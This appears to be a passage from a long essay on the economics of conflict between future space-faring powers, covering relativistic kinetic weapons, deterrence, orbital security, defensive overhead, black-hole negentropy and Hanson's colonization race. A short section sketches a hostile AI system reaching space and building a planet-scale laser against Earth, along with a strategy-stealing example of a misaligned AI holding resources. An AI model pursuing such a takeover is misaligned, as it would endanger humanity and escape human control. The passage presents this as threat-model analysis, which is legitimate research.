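The damage would also be enormous for anyone living on a planet. If a comet as heavy as Halley's, which weighs at least 2 × 10¹⁴ kg, hit Earth at 50 km/s, it would release about 10,000 times the energy of the world's nuclear weapons, which Korhonen puts at 6.5 billion tons of TNT. Branwen also imagines a billion tons of ice arriving at half the speed of light. The ice would carry more than enough energy to boil away Earth's oceans, and launching it would take only about 35 seconds of the Sun's output if none were wasted. The essay's most extreme weapon, a moon moving at almost the speed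 of light, is much less plausible, because bringing a moon as heavy as Neptune's Triton to even half that speed would take the Sun's whole output for 24,000 years.

The claim that nothing could stop such an attack is weaker. Branwen points out that shattering a billion tons of ice would leave the same mass on the same course. Pushing it aside would work better, but an attacker could dig lasers into an asteroid and shoot at anything the defenders sent. The attack would succeed if the asteroid survived until impact, even if it lost every exchange of fire. But a planet has deeper armour, and oceans to absorb the heat. Branwen admits that it isn't clear who would win, then assumes the attacker would.

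The victim's warning time depends on the weapon. A comet falling freely from the Kuiper Belt takes about 45 years to reach Earth, so a civilization that tracked such bodies would have decades to respond, though an attacker could coat the comet in soot to make it harder to see. Projectiles from another star could arrive only days or months after the light from their launch.

If all four premises hold, each side has reason to attack before the other does. Branwen considers whether the threat of revenge could prevent this. A power could hide a fleet in deep space with orders to attack if broadcasts from home stopped. It could also keep heavy objects flying past a rival's system, ready to change course. But neither threat works if the attacker uses a stolen comet and the victim is unsure who sent it.

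Sandberg answered Branwen's argument in the interview with 80,000 Hours. Sandberg agrees that planets are very vulnerable, and calculates that lasers on a Dyson sphere could vaporise them from many light years away. But an asteroid could miss a space habitat that was 100 metres from its expected position, and a ship that manoeuvres freely is even harder to hit. Sandberg thinks spreading out makes people safer as long as they keep moving, whereas some authors conclude from the danger of first strikes that humanity should never leave Earth.

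Moving 100 metres can save a habitat from a projectile that can't steer, but not from Branwen's asteroids, which can, or from a beam wide enough to cover every place the habitat could have gone. Sandberg's reply is convincing for lone ships and distant stars, but less so for a crowded system where the nearest neighbour controls the full output of a star.

### Survivors and witnesses

A first strike has to destroy almost everything that could hit back, while a deterrent needs to get through only once or twice. For this reason, Korhonen argues that reliable first strikes will always be much harder to build than deterrents. To go unpunished, an attacker must identify the right targets, hit them with enough force, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid punishment by anyone else. If the chances of success at these steps are p₁ to p₄, then

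chance of being struck back = 1 − p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

An attacker that is 95% sure of each step has an 18.5% chance of suffering retaliation. At 90% certainty per step, the chance is 34%. To reduce it to 1%, the attacker would have to be 99.75% sure of each step.

Korhonen suggests that the threat of losing between 1% and 10% of everything might be enough to deter a civilization. The upper figure comes from a study that treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as an adequate deterrent between the United States and Russia. Even if such an attack killed everyone in the ten largest American cities, the victims would make up 7.9% of the population.

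But an 18.5% risk of retaliation deters a power only if waiting seems safer. If a surprise attack by its rival would do as much damage as retaliation, the power does better to strike first when it thinks the rival is more than 18.5% likely to attack. If a surprise attack would do twice as much damage, the threshold falls to about 9%. The risk Korhonen gives would therefore deter a power that feels safe, but perhaps not one that fears an attack. Korhonen thinks the most dangerous powers are fearful civilizations that occupy a single system but can already reach other stars.

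Survivors make the attacker's task harder. Some might live in habitats that the attack missed, or on ships that left before it arrived. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people, growing by 1% a year, would reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but even that is a short time for a power that attacked to secure its long-term future. The attacker could leave automated sentinels to hunt survivors down, but that would make the operation larger and less certain.

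An attacker would also have to consider third parties. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are colonies of the victim's or the attacker's own species, since independent civilizations are probably rare. These colonies would be too far away to save the victim, but once they knew that a neighbour was willing to exterminate others, they might attack it or form an alliance against it. A stronger civilization could even set up an apparently weak target as a decoy to expose aggressors.

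Third parties also affect whether a victim can tell who attacked it. If only two powers are within range of each other, the victim knows. With a hundred powers there are more suspects, which Branwen stresses, but also more witnesses, which Korhonen stresses. Nobody knows which would matter more.

Korhonen's argument relies heavily on distance. Even if the galaxy held a million civilizations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart on average, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years out of date when its weapons arrived. By then the victim could have built a deterrent or settled other stars. Within one solar system, the information is only hours old, and an attacker can see what survived and fire again. Deterrence there would depend on reserves that a rival couldn't find, perhaps in the Kuiper Belt.

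### Crowded orbits

Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that war seems unlikely at some distances but not at others. Two sides far apart in space have time to get out of the way. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are serious dangers. Military scholars disagree about even this case, although they have real satellites and weapons to study.

*Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* (Townsend, 2020) argues that attackers are wrongly believed to dominate in orbit. They have a strong advantage against a single satellite, which follows a predictable path and can carry little protection. A constellation can make up for the loss of a few satellites, so Townsend judges that neither side has the advantage there. Defenders have a slight advantage if the attacker's aim is to stop a country from using space at all. The country can move its signals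 to other satellites, including commercial ones, and an attacker who hits the wrong satellite may bring a third country into the war. The number of active satellites rose from about 500 in 2008 to more than 2,200 in 2019, which made this kind of defence easier.

In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman argues that attackers are gaining an advantage. In 2008 the United States destroyed one of its own satellites, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with a missile shot that cost $40–60 million. Goodman conservatively puts the ratio of the attack's cost to the satellite's at 1 to 4. Cheaper launches and refuelling in orbit would make weapons more mobile, and better tracking makes satellites harder to hide. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) goes further, arguing that attackers have an intrinsic advantage in space, where defenders have neither cover nor fortified positions. Kleitz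 recommends defending by immediate counterattack, but thinks deterrence and arms control could still keep the peace.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Goodman's ratio compares the price of a missile with the value of its target, not with the cost of defending it. A cheap missile that destroys an expensive satellite shows that satellites are fragile, but a country with a thousand cheap satellites might hardly notice losing one. Townsend's assessment accounts for this better, but its categories are subjective and apply to services that can move from one satellite to another. The dispute also affects policy. The Washington Times (2025) reported that American security officials were still debating whether to put offensive weapons in orbit or only defensive systems.

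The two sides agree more about the danger of surprise. Townsend warns that orbital weapons that could hit the ground would be especially destabilising. They would give their targets very little time to react and would be easy to destroy. In a crisis, each country would therefore feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them.

### When one power outgrows the rest

A swarm of solar collectors that could focus its light on a planet would be a far more powerful weapon of this kind. Stone estimates that the contest on Earth settles about 70% of who controls the long-term future and the contest around the Sun about 30%, which leaves almost nothing to the contest for the galaxy. These figures are guesses, but Stone gives more specific reasons for taking the contest around the Sun seriously.

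Stone's model draws on a plan in which 99% of the material comes from the last four years of a 31-year mining operation. If one power invests $500 million and a rival notices four years after the rapid growth has begun, the rival would have to invest about $40 billion to catch up, or almost twice that if it notices a year later. Stone thinks there is about a 20% chance that a power could disguise the early work, for example as asteroid mining, though not for long.

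A rival couldn't easily escape this contest by going to another star first. Without a swarm, it would have to use slow rockets or lasers near Earth, and whoever controlled the Sun's energy could interfere with the lasers before the ship reached full speed.

Readers raised several objections besides those in the opening section. One thought that economies on Earth have so much room to grow that someone could gain a decisive advantage without leaving the planet. Another doubted that anyone could keep a programme larger than Apollo secret, and thought that radiation and the difficulty of sending power between planets would make it harder for one side to dominate permanently. Stone accepts that a superintelligence on Earth might defeat a swarm run by a less capable AI.

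In a related argument, AI systems differ in where they can operate rather than in how clever they are. Companies, police forces and governments might control the AI systems that protect humanity, and might have no mandate or wish to settle space. A hostile AI system that reached space could then use the resources they had left untouched to build weapons, such as a laser with a beam wider than the Earth. On this argument, defenders must control enough resources to defeat any weapon that others could build from the rest.

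The difference in energy is large enough to make this a concern. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. If a swarm caught a millionth of that output and focused it on Earth, the light would be more than 2,000 times as strong as sunlight. With a thousandth of the Sun's output, the beam would deliver a gigajoule to every square metre in about a third of a second.

One reader replied that large, thin structures in space are fragile, so an AI system on Earth might destroy a giant laser with a cheap projectile. Earth would then have the advantage until the swarm had grown much stronger. A hostile AI system could respond by building farther away, or by using many small collectors instead of one large structure. The situation still wouldn't be peaceful, because the power on Earth would have a reason to shoot early, while a projectile is still enough, and the power in space would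 have a reason to hide what it is doing.

### The most dangerous period

The most dangerous time is probably from the start of self-copying industry in space until several powers have spread out and hidden enough reserves to survive an attack. During those years or decades they would be close together, with most of their people and factories on planets or in predictable orbits. Wiblin likewise calls humanity maximally vulnerable while it remains clustered around the Earth, Mars or a swarm around the Sun. Wiblin is thinking of alien attackers and considers such an attack very unlikely in the next thousand years, but rival powers from Earth would already be within range of each other.

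The balance of power could also change faster in this period than at any later time. In the contest formula with m at 1, the fivefold energy lead in Stone's model would give the leader 83% of a disputed prize. A rival with an even chance today could expect only 17% if it waited, and nobody could enforce a promise to give it more. With billions of galaxies at stake, the expected destruction would do little to deter a war unless the war might kill everyone, so a frightened power might well seek to disarm its rival with a quick attack.

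Later conflicts would probably be more local. Millidge expects short wars when rival settlers reach the same galaxy at about the same time, after which the winner would be very hard to dislodge. Powers at neighbouring stars could threaten each other for much longer, but each would have had time to build a deterrent, and a power that held thousands of systems could survive the loss of one.

The most dangerous period isn't necessarily the most wasteful. If a war in the solar system delayed expansion by a thousand years, Ord's figures imply that only about 0.00002% of the reachable galaxies would move out of reach. The loss would be far greater if nobody survived, or if the survivors remained rivals as they settled other stars and stayed armed against one another for billions of years.

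## What permanent defence would cost a mature civilization

If a power has settled its galaxies and goes ten billion years without being attacked, but never dares to relax its defences, its only loss is defensive overhead. Part of that overhead is direct spending on sensors, weapons and guards, which Millidge expects to take a fairly small share of a prepared galaxy's resources. The rest is the efficiency the power gives up by arranging everything to be hard to hit, which Millidge considers a large loss.

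### A galaxy arranged for defence

The defensive posture Millidge describes has six main parts. Most of them would be useful even without enemies, so only some of the resources they use are wasted.

| Part of the posture | Peaceful use | What only the threat requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen taken out of stars | Burning the fuel more completely than a star does | Scattering it among billions of habitats |
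| Mobile habitats | Living space and computing | Random orbits and the propellant to change them |
| Sensor networks | Astronomy, and warning of dust and stray rocks | Spare sensors that move and hide |
| Laser stations | Sending power between stars, launching ships | Enough overlapping stations to meet a swarm |
| Hidden reserves | Insurance against accidents | Keeping factories cold, dark and idle |
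| Retaliatory forces | None | All of it |

Taking hydrogen out of stars may bring a net gain in energy, so a peaceful power might well do it too. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star like the Sun turns about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass, so lifting out the gas and burning all of it could give several times as much energy as the star would have. Lifting the gas out of the Sun would take as much energy as the Sun radiates in tens of millions of years, but that is less than 0.1% of what the fuel would yield.

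Random orbits are more of a problem. Millidge suggests that everything large should change its orbit every few thousand years. A habitat that changed its speed by 1 km/s every 5,000 years, using fusion rockets like those Armstrong and Sandberg describe, would use up half its mass in about 90 million years. But a change of 1 m/s is enough against an enemy in Andromeda. By the time a beam arrived, the habitat would be up to 1,000 AU from where the attacker expected it, and the attacker would need 6,000 years of a star's output to cover every place it could be. Making one such change every 5,000 years uses about 8% of the habitat's mass over ten billion years, and making one every 100,000 years uses about 0.4%.

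Nearer enemies make dodging much harder. An attack from 100 light years away relies on information that is 200 years old when it arrives, so a habitat would have to change course at least once a century, and by far more each time. No rocket could make a hundred million changes of 1 km/s, even if it turned all its fuel into light. Habitats might avoid this limit by throwing ballast to one another and catching it, which uses energy but no mass. Otherwise, a power with close neighbours would have to rely on armour and retaliation.

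Armour and weapons could take a small or large share of a civilization's resources. The 40 metres of ice considered earlier added 4% to the mass of a billion-tonne habitat, although the ice could also be stored for use as fuel. By the V/g rule, deterring attack takes 0.1% of a power's resources if the offence-defence ratio is 1,000 and 10% if it is 10.

A civilization needs only small reserves to guard against accidents. Sandberg and Armstrong showed that a system can have some chance of lasting forever if it adds backup copies at a logarithmic rate, making roughly the same number of new copies each time its age grows tenfold. This works because accidents destroy copies one at a time. An enemy would try to destroy them all at once, so a power that fears attack needs more copies and has to hide them. A factory that stands idle for a billion years is wasted, but hidden raw matter isn't if the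 power eventually uses it.

### Density against dispersal

A dense computing centre can compute faster than a scattered one because its parts can exchange signals more quickly, but it is also an obvious target. Millidge describes this trade-off as permanent, since a laser attack would arrive without warning and a concentrated power would have no time to scatter.

A signal crosses a computer the size of the Earth in about 0.04 seconds, so a mind that had to hear from all its parts before taking its next step could take over 20 steps a second there. If a power spread ten billion habitats evenly through the disc of the Milky Way, neighbours would be about nine light years apart, and the same mind spread across two neighbouring habitats could take only one step every nine years.

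How much value dispersal destroys depends on what the power wants to compute. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish parallel goals, such as creating happy lives, which separate places can pursue at the same time, from serial goals, which need the whole civilization to be up to date before each new step. Dispersal hardly affects parallel goals, because each habitat can still contain a dense computer. Serial goals would be slow on the largest scale even in peace, because a message takes 326 million years to cross a civilization the size of a supercluster. Such a civilization could complete only about 30 steps in ten billion years. The threat of attack therefore accounts only for the delay that a peaceful layout would have avoided.

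A mature power may not be short of computing speed, either. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that the most physically realistic computers lose energy to a kind of friction, which shrinks as they run more slowly. A power limited by energy, with plenty of time, would choose to compute slowly anyway. It wouldn't slow down indefinitely, because errors keep building up and correcting them takes energy too. But a power that already computes slowly loses less by waiting for messages.

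### When the best machines are easy targets

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt gave what may be the strongest reason to expect defence to have a high overhead. The most efficient megastructures may be easy targets that can't change course fast enough to dodge. If so, a power that defends itself loses the difference in efficiency between the best machines it could build and the best it can protect, however few resources it puts into weapons. Greenblatt still generally expects defence to take few resources, because whoever arrives first can fortify a place while attackers have to cross a huge distance.

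The astronomer Brian Lacki's *Ground to Dust* (2025) warns that megastructures are not indestructible. One collision in a Dyson swarm can throw off fragments that cause more collisions, until little is left but dust. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), an account of this work, notes that only a limited number of belts can fit into a swarm without crossing. The collectors in a dense swarm would therefore have to keep to precise orbits, which would make them easy to aim at. If they dodged at random, they might hit one another. An attacker might need to destroy only enough of the swarm to start a cascade of collisions.

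Losing the use of Dyson swarms might not matter much if habitats can fuse hydrogen for their own power, but losing black holes could be far worse, because feeding matter into one can release about eight times as much energy as fusion. A power that had to rely on fusion because every black-hole power plant was too exposed to attack would get 88% less energy from the same fuel.

Millidge proposes keeping the power plant but treating it as expendable. It would beam its energy to computers that move around far away, so an attack would destroy the plant without destroying anyone's mind. A civilization that is never attacked would lose only the energy wasted in beaming and the resources used to build spare plants. This seems right for machinery that is quick to rebuild. It works less well if a plant takes millions of years to produce as much energy as it took to build, or if an enemy can keep destroying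 it with little effort.

### Why dividing black holes might be wasteful

Wei Dai suggests in *Fair division of blackhole negentropy*, an online post about game theory, that black holes may be worth more whole than divided. If he is right, rival powers might get less out of their matter by keeping it apart, even if nobody destroys or abandons any of it.

The argument starts from entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Useful activity creates entropy, and a civilization has to put it somewhere. *Negentropy* is the difference between a system's entropy and the most it could hold, so it measures how much more activity the system can support. Black holes have a very large capacity for entropy. The University of Mississippi's *Black-Hole Entropy* gives the Sun's entropy as about 10⁵⁸ in natural units, and that of a black hole with the same mass as 10⁷⁷.

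The entropy of a black hole is proportional to the area of its surface. Its radius grows in proportion to its mass, so its area grows with the square of the mass. If everyone puts a total mass M into one hole, the capacity is proportional to M². If n powers instead keep equal and separate holes, the total is

n × (M/n)² = M²/n.

Two powers with equal shares of matter that won't pool them therefore get, together, half the capacity they could have had. Ten get a tenth, and a hundred get a hundredth. Powers with unequal shares lose less. If one owns 90% of the matter and another owns 10%, they keep 82% of the capacity.

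Dai's post was about how to share the gains from pooling. Suppose Alice has 3 units of matter and Bob has 2. Their capacities are 9 and 4 separately, and 25 together. The Shapley value, a standard rule in cooperative game theory, gives each person the average of what they add by joining first and by joining last. Alice adds 9 or 21, so she gets 15, and Bob adds 4 or 16, so he gets 10. Both get more than they would alone, and in this case the split is also proportional to mass.

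Rivals may still refuse to pool their matter in a black hole, because nobody can take it back out and whoever controls the space around the hole could shut the others out. This is a severe commitment problem, since a power would have to trust its partners for as long as it meant to use the hole.

Distance makes pooling matter wasteful even for civilizations that cooperate. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that if a civilization expanded at the speed of light and shipped everything home, only 7.7% of the mass it could reach would be left. Pooling would still be worthwhile, because a black hole's capacity grows with the square of its mass. That 7.7% in one black hole would have about 200 times the capacity of all the original matter in separate supercluster-sized holes.

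### Is entropy capacity worth anything?

These enormous ratios matter only if value rises in proportion to entropy capacity. Dai acknowledged that it might not, and that some kinds of universe may have better places to put entropy than black holes.

Erasing a bit of information takes an amount of energy proportional to the temperature of the place that receives the waste heat. Black holes originally appealed for this reason, because they can be far colder than the sky is today. Baker (2015), in *Advanced civilizations do not exist?*, reproduces an older note in which Dai expected advanced civilizations to live near them to use this advantage. By the standard formula, a black hole with the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ degrees above absolute zero, so erasing a bit takes about 50 million times less energy than at the sky's present temperature of 3 degrees.

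The sky is cooling as the universe expands. According to Sandberg and colleagues, it will become colder than a black hole of a billion solar masses in 520 billion years and reach its lowest possible temperature, 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, in about 1.4 trillion years. The energy in one solar mass could then erase about 10¹⁰⁰ bits, whereas a black hole of that mass could hold only roughly 10⁷⁷. Even a black hole made from all the matter within reach would hold fewer bits than that matter's energy could erase with the sky as a heat sink. At a fixed temperature, the number of bits erased is proportional to the energy used, so dividing the matter among a hundred powers would not reduce the total they could erase.

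Near the lowest temperature the universe will reach, a civilization the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Bennett and colleagues also dispute the reason for waiting for the universe to cool. They argue that one bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error whatever the temperature of the sky, because today's universe is full of other systems that can absorb entropy. On their account, waiting helps only once a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up. Even then, the number of erasures in their model is proportional to the amount of matter, not to its square.

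Another objection is that computers may not need to produce much entropy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Negentropy Overrated?* that a reversible computer can undo its intermediate steps instead of erasing them. In one example, applying a function 128 times in a row takes about 2,100 steps instead of 128, and eleven times the memory, but generates no waste heat. Space and time would then limit computing much more than negentropy would. Critics replied that correcting errors still produces heat, but Christiano expects engineers could make errors very rare. He also conceded that his argument assumes running the same computation a second time adds no value. Someone who thinks a second, identical happy life is as good as the first may therefore still want more negentropy.

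Large black holes would also make slow computers. Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, calculate that the information a hole can store grows with the square of its radius, but the time needed to retrieve it grows with the cube. Ten small holes made from one large one would store a tenth as much in total and return it a thousand times faster. Dvali and Osmanov therefore expect advanced civilizations to make many microscopic holes. This gives powers that compute with black holes a reason to keep them small and separate, though a large hole could still serve as a dump, since nobody needs to retrieve the waste. However, the small holes' intense radiation would make them hard to hide.

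The reduction to 1/n is therefore best seen as an extreme case. It applies to powers that value irreversible computing, want it before the cosmic background cools, and could have trusted one another with a shared black hole if there had been no threat.

### How likely is cheap defence?

In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered rivals with locust-like values, who want only to grow and consume. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. If it also likes building weapons for their own sake, it has no reason to agree to limit them, so its neighbours would have to match its arsenal. Carlsmith suggested that the best futures would probably require preventing or restraining such values, despite the dangers of giving anyone that much control.

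In a comment on the talk, Greenblatt disagreed that competition with locusts would probably use up much of the galaxy's resources. Greenblatt estimated an 80% chance or so that space favours defence in most respects, and an expected loss of about 20% of the value if locusts were left completely unchecked. Greenblatt accepted that serious precautions would be necessary if defence was weak, or while that was uncertain.

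The two figures fit together if locusts destroy nothing when defence is strong and everything when it is weak, since

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 100% = 20%.

Greenblatt's expected loss of 20% would rise to 28% if a strong defence still had an overhead of 10%. It would fall to 16% if the overhead were 5% and a weak defence still saved 40% of the value. The 20% also includes resources that locusts take and use for their own ends, which are a transfer rather than conflict waste.

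Greenblatt's 80% is a personal judgement, not the result of a calculation. When others asked for reasons, Greenblatt cited the distances and the head start of whoever arrives first, but also raised soft megastructures as a major counterargument. Carlsmith, who claims no expertise in the physics, was surprised by how often people say they are confident that defence has the advantage. The energy needed to deflect a projectile supports Greenblatt's view, but given the uncertainty about swarms and nearby enemies, 80% is hard to justify as more than a reasonable guess.

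### From less than 1% to more than 90%

The table below is illustrative. It multiplies the surviving shares, as in the earlier formula. The optimistic column assumes an offence-defence ratio of 1,000, distant enemies, a change of 1 m/s every 100,000 years and goals that fit inside single habitats. The pessimistic column assumes a ratio of 10 and a change every 5,000 years. It also assumes that minds too large to be safe are necessary for a tenth of what the power values. The figures for armour and reserves are guesses.

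| Share of value lost | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, lasers and retaliatory forces | 0.1% | 10% |
| Armour and idle reserves | 0.1% | 5% |
| Propellant for changing orbits | 0.4% | 8% |
| Dispersed computing | 0.1% | 10% |
| *Overhead so far* | *0.7%* | *29%* |
| Using fusion instead of black-hole power | 0% | 88% |
| **Total overhead** | **0.7%** | **91%** |

Weapons account for little of the difference between the totals. A power that could safely keep its black-hole plants would lose 29% even in the pessimistic case. If that power shared the universe with nine equal rivals, and valued only the entropy capacity they could have had by pooling their matter, it would lose 93%.

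## Racing to claim unowned stars and galaxies

If defence is strong, whoever settles a galaxy first can probably keep it, so powers would do better to claim empty galaxies than to conquer occupied ones. Each would then spend resources on arriving before the others. This spending counts as conflict waste even if nobody fires a weapon, because powers that trusted one another to share would have much less reason to hurry.

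### Hanson's model of the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models a race in which settlers spread through mostly empty space from one "oasis", such as a star, to another. A colony grows on local resources and then launches seeds, ships that can start new colonies. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first. Colonies differ in their values, make their own decisions, and keep spreading for so long that the fastest lineages come to dominate the frontier.

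Suppose a colony can launch N seeds once it has grown for a while, and on average one in every A seeds survives the flight. The colony then founds N/A new colonies on average. If each generation advances x light years and takes T years from one landing to the next, the lineage moves at an average speed of x/T. The lineage at the front has the highest x/T among those that can at least replace themselves, which requires N/A to be 1 or more.

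A lineage with N/A well above 1 can't stay in front, because another could launch sooner with fewer seeds, still replace itself, and pull ahead. Competition therefore lowers N/A until, on average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found a colony.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the number of seeds a colony can launch doubles every ten years, one seed in ten survives, and each flight covers 10 light years at half the speed of light.

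| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | New colonies | Average speed of the lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,024 | 102 | 0.083c |
| 50 | 32 | 3.2 | 0.143c |
| 33 | 10 | 1 | 0.188c |

Colonists who wait a century have by far the most descendants per generation, but they take 1.2 million years to cross 100,000 light years. The hastiest colonists take about 530,000 years and find every star on the way unclaimed.

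In the full model, colonists also choose how fast and far to travel and how tough a ship to use. Toughness is extremely valuable. If the risk per light year is constant, halving that risk reduces A to its square root, so a million tougher seeds are worth as much as a trillion plain ones.

Colonists who prefer to stay and build something lasting fall behind, so those in the lead come to value mainly what keeps them there. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) expects descendants who fall behind to keep these values and hurry after the frontier. This outcome depends on our descendants not coordinating strongly during a crucial era.

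Wei Dai debated the model with Hanson in 1998 and suggested that colonists in the same area could police the race. In an email headed *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson replied that everyone would already be moving at the fastest sustainable speed, so the resources needed to catch a cheat would grow roughly exponentially with the cheat's lead. Dai then suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said the question needed a model.

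### How much the race would burn

Hanson's 1998 paper is mainly an attempt to explain why we see no aliens. Despite its title, it gives no estimate of the share of resources the race would destroy, and it predicts that large amounts would go *unused*. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry want only resources that support rapid growth, and catching most of a star's light or taking the star apart may be too slow. In the invented example above, the fastest colonists leave each star after launching only ten ships.

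A more patient power could still use what the first wave of settlers left behind. Hanson mentions that slower waves might do this, but doesn't model them. A second wave from the same origin at 79% of the first wave's speed would have covered about half as much volume as the first.

In the 2026 discussion of strategy-stealing, a commenter named Toby, apparently Toby Ord, said he once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of a galaxy's resources. After looking into it, he lowered his credence to about 30%. He pointed out that Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, and thought most people who know of the papers don't realise this.

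The loss could be that small even if a race across the galaxy lasted a million years and used every star's entire output. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so the race would use only 0.01% of its lifetime light. Such a star turns about 0.07% of its mass into light over that time, so the race would use less than a ten-millionth of the energy in its matter.

The same commenter doubted that selection would have time to work. Crossing the galaxy in steps of 10 light years would take 10,000 generations, but probes could probably reach every star in one or two hops. He thought selection mattered more between galaxies, but even there, Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to launch probes from one solar system to every reachable galaxy would leave few generations for locust-like values to evolve.

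### Racing without giving up one's values

A civilization could also have locust-like values from the start. In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they too could race to the most distant galaxies first and create good lives afterwards.

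The Eudaimonians' probes would need instructions for what to do later. These could be as short as an order to obey messages that follow behind the frontier. Every probe already needs an AI system, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge, so the instructions might increase the data by only one part in a billion. Data would be a small part of a probe's mass, so Shulman suggested that the instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a delay of less than four days. At 0.99c, they could make up the difference by using less than one part in ten billion more energy.

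The accelerating expansion of space ends the race for unclaimed galaxies before a tiny handicap can matter, though the same handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe full of them. Shulman also argued that digital instructions needn't mutate as genes do, because probes can compare copies and correct errors.

This kind of copying is the strategy-stealing that Dai and Greenblatt disagreed about. Paul Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* opens with an example in which humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI system with other goals controls 1%. If the humans form 99 groups that each gain influence as effectively as the AI system, they should end up with 99% of the universe.

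One reader of Shulman's post wondered who would build probes to create happiness for others when probes that only reproduce are simpler. Shulman thought a huge project with something to offer would attract more support than one that made nothing but more probes. Another reader agreed with Shulman's basic point but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control to race as hard as everyone else and stop only when racing no longer helped. A power that wants to think carefully before it leaves also can't match a rival's early departure without giving up the time to think.

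Shulman's argument is mainly about who ends up with the resources. It doesn't show that the race would consume few of them, because the Eudaimonians have to match the Locusts for as long as extra effort makes them noticeably faster. The Eudaimonians have a reason to stop as the universe fills up. Shulman's examples of extreme waste include taking apart solar systems to build rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of reaching the frontier. Eudaimonians would give up such projects long before the last galaxies were claimed, but Locusts might continue.

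### What extra speed takes

The energy needed to launch a ship rises steeply near the speed of light, while the time it saves keeps shrinking. By the kinetic-energy formula used earlier for projectiles:

| Speed | Launch energy per kilogram | Arrival in Andromeda after a light signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules | 278,000 years |
| 0.99c | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules | 25,000 years |
| 0.999c | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ joules | 2,500 years |
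| 0.9999c | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ joules | 250 years |

Launching a ship at 0.999c instead of 0.99c takes about 3.5 times the energy and makes it 0.9% faster. The energy ratio is higher if the ship has to carry fuel for stopping. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) gives a formula for the launch mass of a ship with a perfect rocket, one that turns all its fuel into light. By that formula, the launch mass more than triples. Each kilogram also takes about 3.5 times the energy to launch, so the same payload takes about 11 times the energy.

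Gas and dust also limit a ship's speed. At 0.999c, the gas in its path heats it about 11 times as strongly as at 0.99c. Sandberg's calculations imply that a metre-wide cube travelling through interstellar gas would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c. A rod one metre long with a cross-section of one square centimetre could reach about 0.9999c. Gas is thinner between galaxies, and shields would help, but each further increase in speed is harder to achieve than the last.

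Launching ships at these speeds takes little energy by cosmic standards. If a power launched one 500-tonne ship towards each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, it would need about five months of the Sun's output at 0.99c, or about a year and a half at 0.999c. Sandberg considers sending ships to 10²² stars at 0.96c. The matter of one solar system, partly converted into energy, could send about 54,000 tonnes to each star. (Sandberg's own figure is ten times lower because of an arithmetic slip.) Sandberg concludes that the resources spent on speed would be very small compared with those the ships could reach.

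### When 1% decides who owns a galaxy

An extra 0.9% of speed may determine who owns a galaxy. If two ships leave for Andromeda together, one at 0.999c and the other at 0.99c, the faster ship arrives about 23,000 years earlier. In that time, even the slow self-copying probe described earlier, which takes 500 years to make a copy, could produce many millions of copies. If defence is strong, the slower ship arrives too late to take the galaxy.

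The advantage is smaller over short distances, where a head start can easily cancel it:

| Distance | Longest head start that 0.999c can overcome against 0.99c |
|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 2 weeks |
| Far side of the Milky Way | 900 years |
| Andromeda | 23,000 years |
| A billion light years | 9 million years |

Over great distances, a power can therefore arrive sooner by waiting for better engines. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a speed increase of one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. A power can also use the delay to gather fuel. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads for a destination 200 light years away at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival could manage only 0.55c at first, but by settling nearby stars and pooling their resources, it can get there in 214 years. The richer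 group could have prevented this by claiming those stars itself.

Where the powers start matters too. Suppose one travels at 0.99c and another at 0.999c, and they leave different places at the same time. The slower one arrives first only at galaxies that are at least 0.9% closer to it than to its rival. Ignoring the expansion of space, these galaxies lie within a ball whose radius is about 55 times the distance between the starting points. For powers that start in the Milky Way and Andromeda, the radius is about 140 million light years, and the ball holds less than a millionth of the volume within the cosmic event horizon. Powers a billion light years apart would divide the reachable universe almost evenly. The 1% speed advantage therefore matters most between close neighbours that leave at nearly the same time, such as factions from one solar system.

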